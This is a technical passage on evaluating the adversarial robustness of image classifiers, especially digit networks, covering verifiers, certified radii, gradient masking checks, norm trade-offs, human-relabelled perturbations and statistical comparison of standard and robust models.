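α,β-CROWN won the annual verification competition in both 2025 and 2026, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, and Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. NeuralSAT came second in 2025. Second place in 2026 went to Vibecheck, which its developers made in two months with an AI coding tool. These are α,β-CROWN's results on some of the 2026 image tasks:

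| Networks | Parameters | Tasks | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, digits and small colour images | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 180 | 25 | 127 | 28 |
| Residual, small photographs in 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Residual, photographs in 200 classes | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
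| VGG-16 | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The first row is the most relevant to digits. Its networks have seven layers of 250 ReLUs (1,750 in total), compared with 72 ReLUs in the network of Carlini and colleagues. α,β-CROWN proved fewer than half of the 53 tasks without a counterexample, but it had only about 30 seconds for each. An experimenter with a few hundred digits can allow far more time for each.

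The number of parameters does not reliably predict how hard a network is to verify. The vision transformers are the smallest networks in the table but have the largest share of unresolved tasks, although the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed these tasks, left out the ones that were easy to prove. The VGG-16 tasks range from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 values, so proving all 18 does not show that whole-image proofs are routine for networks of that size.

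### Cheaper certificates

An incomplete verifier can still provide a certified radius, a distance within which it has proved that no perturbation produces the target class t. To do this, it only has to prove that the source class scores higher than t throughout the region. A radius certified against every wrong class is also valid for each target, but it is usually smaller than the radius that could be certified for that target alone.

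Bound propagation computes limits on the possible values in the network, layer by layer. The simplest version, interval arithmetic, computes l and u as in the example above. CROWN replaces each uncertain ReLU with one line above it and one below. The lower line can have any slope α from 0 to 1, and adjusting the slope improves the bound. In the example with two cancelling units, a slope of 1 gives a worst-case lead of −0.30, and a slope of 0.6 raises it to −0.14.

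A Lipschitz bound limits how fast the lead can change. If the source class leads the target by g, and the lead changes by at most L per unit of perturbation size, then

$$\varepsilon^*_p(x,t) \;\ge\; \frac{g}{L}$$

For a linear model with two classes and no pixel limits, the smallest valid L gives the exact minimum. For a deep network, simple estimates of L combine the steepest possible slope of every layer and ignore any cancellation between units.

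In the two-unit example, the lead is always 0.1 and no perturbation can produce the target. The certified ℓ∞ radii are nevertheless small:

| Method | Certified radius |
|---|---|
| Lipschitz bound, adding the slopes of both units | 0.010 |
| Interval arithmetic | 0.010 |
| Triangle relaxation | 0.048 |
| Splitting into two cases | unlimited |

Tjeng and colleagues measured the same effect on digit networks with two or three layers of 20 units and no robust training. Under ℓ∞, the best certified radius was on average less than half the true targeted minimum, and the gap grew with depth. Some training methods explicitly aim to improve such certificates, so a difference in certified radius between two models may partly reflect how easy each is to certify.

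Randomised smoothing works for networks of almost any size because it needs only their answers. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the image and returns the most frequent class. Let p_s be a lower limit on the probability of the source class under noise and p_t an upper limit on that of the target. The target cannot overtake the source class within an ℓ2 distance of

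$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_s) - \Phi^{-1}(p_t)\Big)$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.25, p_s = 0.90 and p_t = 0.02, the radius is 0.42. For a grey digit, this guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only 0.42/28, or 0.015.

The guarantee is statistical because the probabilities are estimated from a sample, and the sample size also limits the radius that can be certified. Even if the network gave all of 100,000 noisy copies the same class, the certified radius at 99.9% confidence would be about 0.95 for this σ. More importantly, the certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original network, so it does not give a lower bound on the original network's ε*.

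### When a proof is worth the effort

Proofs are most useful when the robust model's advantage is small or when there is reason to think attacks are failing on it. Tjeng and colleagues compared PGD with exact results on digit networks with provably robust training. At ε = 0.1, PGD found errors on 4.11% of test images, and the true figure was 4.38%. For a network trained and tested at ε = 0.4, PGD found errors on 39.2%, and the true figure was 49.0%.

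When the true minimal perturbation was the same size, PGD also tended to succeed less often on networks trained for larger perturbations, which would exaggerate those networks' advantage.

One set of tasks in the 2026 competition contains counterexamples designed to be hard for attacks to find. SuperSimple, a basic tool that relies on PGD, found no counterexamples in 60 tasks, while α,β-CROWN found 45. Counterexamples in real networks are unlikely to be this hard to find, but a verifier is a good check if different attacks disagree widely.

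For small digit networks, the computing time is manageable. Ten images with nine targets and eight bisection steps require 720 checks, which take at most 20 hours per model if each check is limited to 100 seconds. Forty models would take up to about a month on one machine, so it makes sense to verify only one or two of each kind. If the only dispute is which model is more robust, it may be enough to check the robust model once per image and target, at the perturbation size that fooled the standard model.

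Verifiers can also be wrong because of programming errors or rounding. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 results from NeuralSAT and one from α,β-CROWN as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. Proofs are harder to check than counterexamples, which can simply be run through the model again, so a second verifier should confirm any proof that decides the comparison.

If the networks are too large to verify, the experimenter can train smaller ones in the same two ways and verify those, as Carlini and colleagues did. The proofs hold only for the small networks, but they can show whether a training method increases the size of the smallest perturbation that works or only stops attacks from finding it.

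## Checking that a large budget is meaningful

Suppose several attacks find a minimal budget of 0.32 for the robust model and 0.05 for the standard one, and both networks are too large to verify. The 0.32 can still be misleading. The attacks may have missed a smaller perturbation, or the model may resist perturbations only under the norm used. A perturbation that large may also have turned the image of a 3 into an actual 8, in which case the model is right to change its answer.

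### When the gradient is no guide

Gradient masking means that a model's gradients are useless for finding adversarial examples, although small successful perturbations exist. The linear model with two classes shows how this can happen. Its gap g between the logits of the source digit and the target was 3.0, all 784 weight differences v_i had size 0.05, and its minimal ℓ∞ budget was 0.077. Suppose an attack tries to raise the softmax probability of the target, p_t. The effect of pixel i on this probability is

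$$p_t = \frac{1}{1+e^{g}}, \qquad \frac{\partial p_t}{\partial x_i} = p_t\,(1-p_t)\,v_i$$

At a gap of 3.0 the slope is about 0.002 per pixel. PGD uses only its sign, so the attack works. Multiplying every logit by 100 leaves the model's answers and its minimal budget of 0.077 unchanged, but the gap becomes 300 and the slope falls to about 10⁻¹³⁰. The 32-bit numbers that most software uses cannot represent anything so small, so the slope rounds to zero and no pixel moves. The attack then fails even at limits several times the true minimum. An attack on the logit gap would avoid this problem, because the gap has a slope of size 5 at every pixel.

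Defensive distillation, the method that inflates the logits, gave a similar false impression of robustness. The attack of Papernot and colleagues reached its target on only 0.45% of distilled digits. It ranks pixels by their effect on the logits, so a large change in a very unlikely class counts as much as one in the leading class. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) divided the logits by 100 again and ranked pixels by their effect on the softmax output. With these two changes and another small one, the attack succeeded 96.4% of the time and changed 36 pixels on average. On a standard network it succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels, so distillation had added no robustness.

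Masking is common. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) re-examined nine defences from one machine learning conference and found that seven relied on it. They broke six completely and one partly. Some of these defences used operations, such as rounding, that have no usable gradient. An attacker can get past rounding by applying it when computing the model's answer and ignoring it when computing the gradient.

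Adversarial training can also produce masking if the attack used in training is too weak. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* describes digit networks trained against a single gradient step of size 0.3. One of them misclassified only 3.7% of test digits under this attack. The error rose to 17.1% when the attack began with a small random move, and to 29.3% with perturbations computed on a different, standard network. According to the paper, training had made the loss curve sharply around each image, so the gradient there pointed in an unhelpful direction. An experimenter who trains the robust model with single steps to save time risks measuring this effect instead of robustness.

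### Checks for a failed attack

Athalye and colleagues list five signs of masking, and *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) adds further tests. For a comparison with a fixed target class, the most useful are these:

| Check | Sign that the attack failed |
|---|---|
| Raise ε to 1 | some images still do not reach the target |
| Raise ε gradually | the success rate falls at some point |
| Compare one gradient step with many | the single step succeeds more often |
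| Double the number of steps | the measured budgets fall noticeably |
| Run an attack that uses no gradients | it finds smaller perturbations |
| Transfer perturbations from another model | they succeed where the model's own gradients failed |
| Try 100,000 or more random perturbations per image | they find examples that the gradient attack missed |

At ε = 1, the permitted images include real 8s that the model classifies correctly. If an attack starting from a 3 still cannot find an image that the model classifies as an 8, the attack is faulty, however robust the model is.

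Gradient-free attacks should normally do worse, because they use less information. For example, the Boundary Attack follows the decision boundary as the Brendel-Bethge attack does, but it takes random steps and uses only the model's predicted classes. The standard model in the comparison is a convenient source of transferred perturbations. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends making these comparisons image by image, since an average can hide cases where only the weaker attack succeeds.

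Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, show how much the settings can matter. They tested MNIST networks with untargeted PGD at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3. Two of the training methods, logit squeezing and clean logit pairing, add a penalty on the logits and use no adversarial examples. The table gives the accuracy that remained under each attack:

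| Training method | 40 steps of 0.01, one start | 200 steps of 0.2, one start | 200 steps of 0.2, 10,000 starts | Gradient-free attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% | 54.1% |
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% | 44.8% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% | 92.9% |

Under the usual 40-step PGD attack, logit squeezing seems to give most of the benefit of adversarial training, but almost none of that benefit remains after a more thorough search. The gradient-free attack would have revealed this overestimate, because it beat 40-step PGD by 16 points on the logit-squeezed network. It also beat 40-step PGD by 2 points on the adversarially trained network, where using more and larger steps closed the gap.

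A model can pass these checks under one norm and fail them under another. Schott and colleagues tested the adversarially trained model of Mądry and colleagues. Under ℓ∞, the median perturbation was 0.34 with the model's own gradients, 0.36 with numerically estimated gradients and 0.39 with transferred perturbations, which is the expected order. Under ℓ2, the median was 4.8 for the best attack that used the model's own gradients, but only 1.4 for the Boundary Attack. Mądry and colleagues had reported an ℓ2 median above 5.

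Passing every check does not prove that the attack worked. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) gives a counterexample, a defence that adds random noise inside the network and shows none of the five signs. On photographs from 100 classes, an adversarially trained network kept 50.9% accuracy under PGD, and adding the noise seemed to raise this to 60.6%. When the attack averaged the gradient over 25 samples of the noise, accuracy fell to 44.5%, lower than without the noise. Most digit classifiers are deterministic, but one becomes random if the experimenter leaves dropout, a training technique that switches off random units, on during the test.

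Another check is to test the attack itself. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes using the classifier to build a new two-class problem in which adversarial examples are certain to exist. An attack that finds none is too weak, and its failures on the original problem are little evidence that the classifier is robust.

Visually inspecting a model's gradients cannot replace such tests. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) describes a model whose gradients match human perception well but that has very little robustness.

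### Robust under one norm only

Even a correct ℓ∞ budget says little about other kinds of perturbation. Schott and colleagues measured six digit models under three norms, using many attacks and keeping the smallest perturbation for each image. Any wrong class counted as a success. They treated images that the model already misclassified as having a budget of 0. These are the medians:

| Model | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | ℓ0 (pixels) |
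|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 1.1 | 0.08 | 9 |
| Standard network, pixels rounded to 0 or 1 | 0.9 | 0.34 | 11 |
| Nearest neighbour | 1.5 | 0.19 | 10 |
| Adversarially trained (Mądry and colleagues) | 1.4 | 0.34 | 4 |
| Generative | 2.3 | 0.23 | 22 |
| Generative, pixels rounded to 0 or 1 | 1.3 | 0.44 | 36 |

Adversarial training makes the median ℓ∞ perturbation more than four times as large as the standard network's. The ℓ2 median increases by only about a quarter, and the adversarially trained model is easier to fool than the standard one under ℓ0.

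The generative model works differently from an ordinary classifier. For each digit c, Schott and colleagues trained a separate network G_c that draws images of that digit from a short code z. To classify an image, the model looks for the code that lets each network reproduce it best:

$$\text{score}_c(x) \;=\; \max_z \Big[ -\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\,\|G_c(z) - x\|_2^2 \;-\; D(z) \Big]$$

Here σ is a constant and D(z) is a penalty for unusual codes. After some rescaling, the model predicts the digit with the highest score. A perturbation of ℓ2 length 0.5 changes the distance between x and any drawing by at most 0.5, which limits how much the scores can change. Schott and colleagues used this limit to derive a lower bound on the ℓ2 length of the smallest successful perturbation, with a mean of 0.69 over the test images. The bound assumes that the search over codes finds the best one, which they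 consider nearly true in practice. Because the model doesn't provide direct gradients, they also designed an attack specifically for it.

Measuring accuracy at a fixed limit can also change the ranking. At an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3, the adversarially trained model keeps 88% accuracy and the rounded generative model keeps 77%. Ranking them by their medians reverses the order, because adversarial training at 0.3 protects well up to that limit but little beyond it.

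### The effect of rounding alone

These medians confirm that rounding alone can match adversarial training under ℓ∞. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, an iterative attack with a limit of 0.3 raised a rounding network's error to at most 11.4%.

The same experiments show how narrow this robustness is. When the digits were first rotated by 20 degrees, both the rounding network and the model of Mądry and colleagues fell to 65% accuracy under attack, although rotation alone caused less than 5% error. Flipping five randomly chosen pixels as well reduced accuracy to below 50%.

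The experimenter can therefore use rounding as a control, by putting a rounding step in front of the standard model and measuring its ℓ∞ budget again. If the budget rises to about the robust model's level, a learned threshold could explain the robust model's advantage. The attack must ignore the rounding step when it computes gradients, or gradient masking will inflate the measured budget.

### Trade-offs between norms

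The pattern also holds for models trained under other norms. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) compares networks on MNIST under an ℓ0 attack that changes up to 25 pixels and under PGD with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3. A network trained against ℓ∞ perturbations kept 92% accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack and 0% under the ℓ0 attack. One trained against ℓ2 perturbations kept 1% under the ℓ∞ attack and 40% under the ℓ0 attack. The paper also cites three studies from 2019 in which increasing robustness to one kind of perturbation reduced robustness to others.

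One reply is to train against several norms at once, with a separate limit ε_p for each:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \max_{p \in \{1,\,2,\,\infty\}}\;\; \max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon_p} L(\theta, x_i+\delta, y_i)$$

Each update needs three attacks instead of one, and the experimenter must choose three limits. Such a model would be a fairer test of general robustness to small changes, though its budget under any single norm may be smaller than that of a model trained for that norm alone. This training still rewards the model for ignoring every change within the limits, including changes that turn one digit into another.

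### When the image really changes

A classifier can be too insensitive to changes in an image. If someone erases the left side of an 8 so that people read a 3, a model that still outputs 8 is wrong, yet its unchanged prediction counts towards a large minimal budget. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, call such images invariance-based adversarial examples. They are easy to construct for a model that rounds each pixel to black or white. If someone draws the missing strokes of a 4 around a 1 in grey of brightness 0.49, people see a 4, but rounding removes the new strokes and the model still outputs 1.

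Jacobsen and colleagues also built such images automatically, without using the models they meant to test. They took a test digit and searched the training images of other digits for the closest match, allowing rotations of up to 20 degrees, shifts of up to 6 pixels and some stretching. What they did next depended on the norm:

- **ℓ0:** They marked the pixels that differed by more than 0.5 and grouped them into clusters. They then applied different combinations of clusters to the test digit and used a generative network to pick the result that looked most like the new digit. This refinement halved the number of changed pixels.
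- **ℓ∞:** They moved every pixel towards the matching image by at most 0.3. They also chose the target digit to suit the source, for example a 7 or a 4 for a 1.

Forty people then labelled the images, mixed with ordinary test digits. *Fundamental Tradeoffs* extended the study with a limit of 0.4 and with 50 digits that one of the researchers edited by hand. An image counted as changed if at least 70% of people agreed on a new label:

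| Change to the image | Share that people relabelled |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| ℓ0, automatic (25 pixels at the median) | 55% |
| ℓ∞ of 0.3, automatic | 21% |
| ℓ∞ of 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| ℓ∞ of 0.4, automatic | 37% |
| ℓ∞ of 0.4, by hand | 88% |

(The 55% is probably a little high. Jacobsen and colleagues also give a count of 48 out of 100, with 34 unchanged and 18 undecided, and only that count adds up.)

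*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* then reports how often each model agreed with people on the automatically built images that people had relabelled:

| Model | ℓ0 | ℓ∞ of 0.3 | ℓ∞ of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ∞ | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ2 | 27% | 5% | 19% |
| Generative | 58% | 14% | 18% |
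| Generative, rounded | 47% | 0% | 8% |

All five models match human labels on 99% of unmodified digits, so ordinary test accuracy does not reveal the problem. The rounded generative model has the largest ℓ∞ and ℓ0 budgets that Schott and colleagues measured, but it comes last or joint last on both sets of ℓ∞ images. Robustness under more than one norm evidently does not prevent this kind of error.

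The gap between standard and robust models is less certain than it appears in the table. The column for 0.3 is based on only about 21 images. In the earlier study, the standard network's labels matched people's on 54% of the ℓ0 images and none of the ℓ∞ ones, which is no better than the adversarially trained ℓ∞ model, so the contrast depends on the choice of standard network. There is better evidence from networks that share an architecture and differ only in their training budget, where agreement with people fell as the budget rose.

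Even a proof of robustness does not rule out such errors. One certified model is proven to be at least 87% accurate under any ℓ∞ perturbation up to 0.4. On the 100 automatic images at that limit, the model gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people on only 63%. On the hand-edited images, it agreed with people on 12%. The proof is correct, but it assumes that no perturbation within 0.4 changes the digit.

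Such a model can do well on ordinary test digits because few MNIST images lie between two digits. Some features of the test digits also predict the label and are hard to alter. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue to an 8, and an ℓ∞ perturbation of 0.4 hardly affects it.

### How large should a budget be?

The minimal budget therefore has a sensible upper limit, which is the size of the smallest change that makes people see the target digit. A larger budget is an improvement up to that limit, but a model whose budget exceeds it fails to recognize some images that people see as the target digit.

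Distances between real digits give a cruder limit. If the model classifies some real images of the target class correctly, and D_t is the set of those images, then

$$\varepsilon^*_p(x,t) \;\le\; \min_{x' \in D_t} \|x' - x\|_p$$

since changing x into x′ is itself a successful perturbation. Any measured budget above this distance proves that the search failed, and the check needs no attack at all.

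Under ℓ2, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* gives a median distance of just under 9 from an MNIST digit to the nearest image with a different label. The distance to one chosen target label can be larger. People change their answer at much smaller distances. Half of the successful ℓ0 images needed changes to no more than 25 pixels, which have an ℓ2 length of at most √25, or 5. The ℓ2 medians of Schott and colleagues, from 0.9 to 2.3, are well below both figures, so there is still room for improvement under ℓ2.

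Under ℓ∞, distances between real digits are almost no help in judging whether a budget is too large, because two different digits nearly always have some pixel that is black in one and white in the other, which puts them close to 1 apart. The solid grey image at distance 0.5 limits untargeted budgets, but it limits a targeted budget only if the model assigns grey to that target. Human labels give a much stricter limit, somewhere between 0.3 and 0.4 for many grey digits. The adversarially trained model's median budget of 0.34 is within this range, and the rounded generative model's median of 0.44 is above it. The rounded generative model's median ℓ0 budget of 36 pixels also exceeds the 25 pixels that were often enough to change which digit people saw.

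The limit is lower for coloured digits with dim ink. Teal halves the contrast, so a change of 0.4 on the grey digit becomes 0.2, and people probably start to see a different digit at about half the perturbation size. Changing only the colour has no such limit, since a red 3 turned green is still a 3.

A better measure of distance would solve the problem in principle, but finding one is as hard as classifying the digits. *Fundamental Tradeoffs* proves this for any distance that always places images of the same digit closer together than images of different digits. With such a distance, a classifier could label every image correctly by choosing the nearest example from a set containing one example of each digit.

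In practice, the experimenter has to mix a sample of each model's final perturbed images with unmodified digits and have several people name the digits without knowing the target. The budget is still within the sensible range if people mostly name the source digit, but a larger one would be no improvement if they mostly name the target. The reverse test counts how often each model gives the new label to images that people have relabelled. This test takes little work for grey digits because the images and labels from the human study are public.

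### Smaller training budgets and varied training data

Training with a smaller budget only partly fixes excessive insensitivity. Adversarial training gives little robustness to perturbations larger than the training budget. A network trained at 0.2 kept 6% accuracy under PGD at 0.3, and one trained at 0.3 kept 7% at 0.4. But insensitivity to real changes in the digit extends beyond the training budget. On relabelled images at 0.3 and above, the network trained at 0.2 agreed with people less often than the standard network did.

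Slightly rotating and shifting each training digit before the attack also made the resulting models agree with people more often, but those trained against large perturbations still did worse than the standard network.

These results are a reason not to use the customary training budget of 0.3 for grey digits, because at that budget people already read a fifth to a quarter of the deliberately altered digits differently. A budget of 0.1 or 0.2 avoids most of this problem, but the robustly trained model then shows a smaller measured advantage over the standard model.

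## Comparing the standard and the robust model

Even when the minimal budgets for both models are reliable, the result of comparing their averages depends heavily on which images and searches the averages include.

### Pairing images and targets

It is best to compare two budgets at a time, one from the standard model S and one from the robust model R, for the same image x and target t. Their ratio is

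$$r(x,t) \;=\; \frac{\varepsilon^*_R(x,t)}{\varepsilon^*_S(x,t)}$$

and a value above 1 means that the robust model is harder to fool in that case.

Comparing the two models on the same images helps because some digits are easy to alter whichever network classifies them. Bosman, Berger and colleagues, in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, used a complete verifier to measure untargeted ℓ∞ budgets for 12 standard MNIST networks. The rank correlation between two networks' budgets on the same test images averaged 0.39 and ranged from 0.13 to 0.72. In separate work, Bosman, Münz and colleagues found that budgets also differ significantly between digit classes in most MNIST classifiers.

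If the budgets of two models have the same standard deviation σ and a correlation of ρ, the average difference over n paired images has a variance of 2σ²(1 − ρ)/n, compared with 2σ²/n for two separate sets of n images. At a correlation of 0.39, pairing therefore reduces the variance about as much as using 64% more images. The correlation between a standard and a robust model may be lower, which would reduce this benefit.

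The main comparison should include only images that both models classify correctly. If each model's average leaves out only that model's own errors, an inaccurate model can look more robust than it is. Bosman and colleagues trained one fully connected network in several ways and tested each version on 100 digits. The version trained with PGD at a limit of 0.3 had a mean budget of 0.290, and the version trained with single gradient steps at 0.2 had a mean of 0.223. The standard version's mean was about 0.07. But the PGD version classified only 77 of the 100 digits correctly, while the single-step version got all of them right. If errors count as a budget of 0, both versions average 0.223.

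Keeping only the images that both models classify correctly can also distort the sample when the data are biased. The standard networks that Arjovsky and colleagues trained on red and green digits were only 17.1% accurate when the colours were reversed. The selection would discard most of that test set, and in many of the remaining images the colour might happen to match the label. Experimenters should therefore report results separately for matching and conflicting colours, along with the number of images dropped from each group.

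### Medians and failed searches

The median of the ratios is a better summary than the mean because a few very large values hardly affect it. Bosman and colleagues found that the budgets of 11 of their 12 standard networks were consistent with a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of large values. Most of their adversarially trained MNIST networks did not fit that distribution, so a test that assumes it for both models would be risky. The share of pairs with a ratio above 1 is also worth reporting, since the median can be 4 even if the robust model is easier to fool in a fifth of the pairs.

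Failed searches should count as "at least this large", because leaving them out would discard many of the largest budgets. When a verifier runs out of time, the budget is at least the largest size it proved safe. When an attack finds nothing up to a limit of 0.5, the measured budget is above 0.5, but the true budget may be smaller.

A failed search on the robust model still gives a lower limit for the ratio, and a failed search on the standard model gives an upper limit. If both searches fail, the ratio may be unknown. The experimenter can calculate the median twice, once with every uncertain ratio at its lowest possible value and once with them all at their highest. If both medians are above 1, the failed searches cannot change which model is more robust by this measure.

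It is hard to predict which model will have more unfinished searches. Carlini and colleagues had far more on the standard network than on the robust one. Bosman and colleagues saw the opposite, with 3 checks running out of time on a small standard network and 178 on its PGD-trained version.

### A comparison with proven minima

The experiment by Carlini and colleagues is the closest published match to this comparison. They arbitrarily chose ten digits and used nine targets for each. Their small network had about 20,000 weights and an accuracy of 97%.

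The searches finished on both networks in 35 of the 90 cases. The table gives the average ℓ∞ sizes for these and for other selections of cases, with ratios calculated from the averages:

| Cases | Standard | Robust | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 solved for both, proven minimum | 0.039 | 0.165 | 4.2 |
| 35 solved for both, attack result | 0.042 | 0.180 | 4.3 |
| all solved for each network (38 and 81) | 0.038 | 0.193 | 5.1 |
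| all 90, smallest perturbation found | 0.061 | 0.203 | 3.3 |

Only the first row compares proven minima for the same images and targets. The paper reports the change as a 423% improvement, but a budget 4.2 times as large is an increase of about 320%.

The 35 matched cases may not be typical. By subtraction, the other 55 cases have average upper bounds of about 0.075 for the standard network and 0.227 for the robust one, a ratio of only 3.0. Many of the searches on the standard network had not finished, so its true minima could be smaller and the ratio larger. Still, the standard network was especially easy to fool in most of the matched cases.

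In 7 of the 35 cases, the robust network was easier to fool than the standard one, with a minimum perturbation 12.8% smaller on average. For a minimum perturbation of 0.039, that is a difference of 0.005, five times the search's precision of 0.001, so rounding is an unlikely explanation. Adversarial training evidently does not increase the minimum perturbation for every image and target, even when it increases the average fourfold.

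The proven minima were on average 12.3% below the attack results on the standard network and 11.2% below on the robust one, so the attack alone would have given nearly the right ratio of averages. It would have been less reliable for individual pairs, because a 12% error is about as large as the typical difference in the seven reversed cases.

The errors also tended to cluster by image. For one image of a 9, the robust network's proven minima were 21% to 47% below the attack results, depending on the target. The results for an image's nine targets are therefore not independent, and the 35 cases come from at most ten images.

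The gain may also be specific to ℓ∞. Over all 90 cases, the smallest ℓ1 perturbations found averaged 7.49 for the standard network and 8.13 for the robust one, an increase of only 8.5%. This evidence is weak because only six of the standard network's ℓ1 searches finished, and Carlini and colleagues left ℓ1 out of their comparison of the two networks.

### When robustness curves cross

An average or a median compares the models at a single point. A robustness curve shows what happens at every perturbation size. For forced targets, it gives the share of the N image-target pairs in which no perturbation of size ε or less produces the target:

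$$C(\varepsilon) \;=\; \frac{1}{N}\,\#\{(x,t) : \varepsilon^*(x,t) > \varepsilon\}$$

The median budget is the perturbation size at which this share falls to one half, and the mean budget is the area under the whole curve.

*Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, 2019) proposed replacing measurements at a single perturbation size with robustness curves. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) reviewed 22 papers from three machine learning conferences and found that 12 reported results for only one perturbation size.

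The size of the perturbation limit can decide which model seems better. Among the standard MNIST networks that Bosman and colleagues verified, one was robust on 100% of the training digits it classified correctly at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.012, and another on 93%. At a limit of 0.04, the first was robust on 49% and the second on 66%.

Risse and colleagues found the same problem among robust training methods on CIFAR-10. The table shows the share of test images that each network misclassified under ℓ∞ attack:

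| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60% | 99% | 100% |
| Adversarial | 38% | 68% | 92% |
| Robust loss | 43% | 57% | 73% |
| Adversarial, with wider margins | 42% | 63% | 84% |
| Wider margins under ℓ1 and ℓ∞ | 54% | 74% | 91% |

Adversarial training is the best method at perturbation size 1/255 and the worst of the four robust ones at 8/255. It has also been proved that, for any two sets of sizes with none in common, data and two classifiers can be constructed so that one classifier does better at every size in the first set and the other does better at every size in the second.

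The standard network is the worst at all three sizes in the table, so crossing curves are a greater problem when comparing robust models with each other. A standard and a robust curve can still cross near a perturbation size of zero if adversarial training lowers accuracy on unmodified images. Bosman and colleagues' PGD-trained network had a clean accuracy of 78%, compared with 94% for the standard network. Under a PGD attack limited to 0.2, its accuracy was 68% and the standard network's was 0.1%. If the experimenter uses only images that both models classify correctly, both untargeted curves start at 100% and this crossing disappears.

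Plotting the training budget on the same graph is also useful. Risse and colleagues saw a bend in an MNIST network's curve near 0.1, the budget used in training. They suggest that training may have moved the decision boundary just beyond that distance for many images, which would improve accuracy at 0.1 but help little against larger perturbations.

The paired ratios are still needed alongside the curves, because a curve does not show which image each budget belongs to. The robust model's curve can be higher everywhere even if that model is easier to fool than the standard one on some images.

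A curve also does not show how many perturbations succeed. *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?* (Olivier and Raj, 2023) gives the example of a defence that removes 99% of the successful perturbations around every image. An attack may still find one of the same size as before among the remaining 1%. To estimate how common successful perturbations are under ℓ2, Olivier and Raj pick random directions from the image and measure how far an attack has to turn from each direction to find one. They found that higher accuracy under attack does not necessarily mean far fewer successful perturbations.

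### Ranking models by the whole curve

*Adversarial Frontiers*, published in July 2026, replaces accuracy at one ε with a ranking based on the whole curve of accuracy against ε. It measures the curves with ensembles of minimum-norm attacks. The algorithm that builds an ensemble starts with no attacks and repeatedly gives more queries to the attack that most improves the AttackBench optimality score per additional query. This produces ensembles with 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries, and each larger ensemble extends the previous one.

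These ensembles were built using 17 robust models and tested on 13 others. They were compared with AutoAttack, a widely used set of four attacks that measures accuracy at one fixed ε. Running AutoAttack at several values of ε gave an approximate curve for the comparison. With 12,000 queries, the new ensembles had an optimality score equal to or better than AutoAttack's on all 13 models under ℓ1, 12 under ℓ2 and 10 under ℓ∞.

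The ranking uses a measure called the Defense Optimality Index. For each image, it takes the largest minimal budget of any model in the pool. These budgets define the curve of an imaginary best model. If A(f) is the area under model f's curve and A_best the area under the imaginary model's curve, the index is

$$\text{DOI}(f) \;=\; \frac{A(f)}{A_{\text{best}}}$$

Suppose one model has budgets of 0.1 and 0.3 for two images, and another has 0.2 for both. The imaginary best model has 0.2 and 0.3, an average of 0.25. Both real models average 0.2, so each has an index of 80%, but their curves cross. At a limit of 0.15, the first model is robust on one image and the second on both. At 0.25, the first is still robust on one image and the second on neither. The index avoids an arbitrary choice of ε, but it doesn't show the perturbation sizes at which a model is strong or weak, as the paper acknowledges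 for areas in general.

The ranking of defences changed with the perturbation size ε. The paper compared 20 CIFAR-10 defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack at ten values of ε. Under ℓ2, 17 of the 20 moved by at least five places. On ImageNet, all ten defences moved by at least two places under ℓ∞. These counts do not measure the differences in accuracy, and models with nearly equal accuracy can easily change places.

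The choice of norm matters as well. The CIFAR-10 defence with the highest index under ℓ∞ came 16th under ℓ2.

With only two digit models to compare, the index adds little to the paired ratios and the curves. Its scores also depend on which models are in the pool, so adding a third model can change the scores of the first two. The budgets are untargeted. All the attacks use gradients, so a model with gradient masking could rank too high.

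### Uncertainty from images and seeds

A confidence interval for the difference between two particular networks only has to account for the choice of images. The usual method is the bootstrap, which draws a new sample of the same size from the test images, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the median ratio. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the medians form the interval. Each image should be drawn together with all nine of its targets, because their budgets are related.

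A hundred images are often enough for a rough average. For one network, Bosman and colleagues found a mean perturbation budget of 0.072 on 100 digits and 0.067 on 400 others. The standard deviation on the 100 digits was 0.038, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.007 for the mean.

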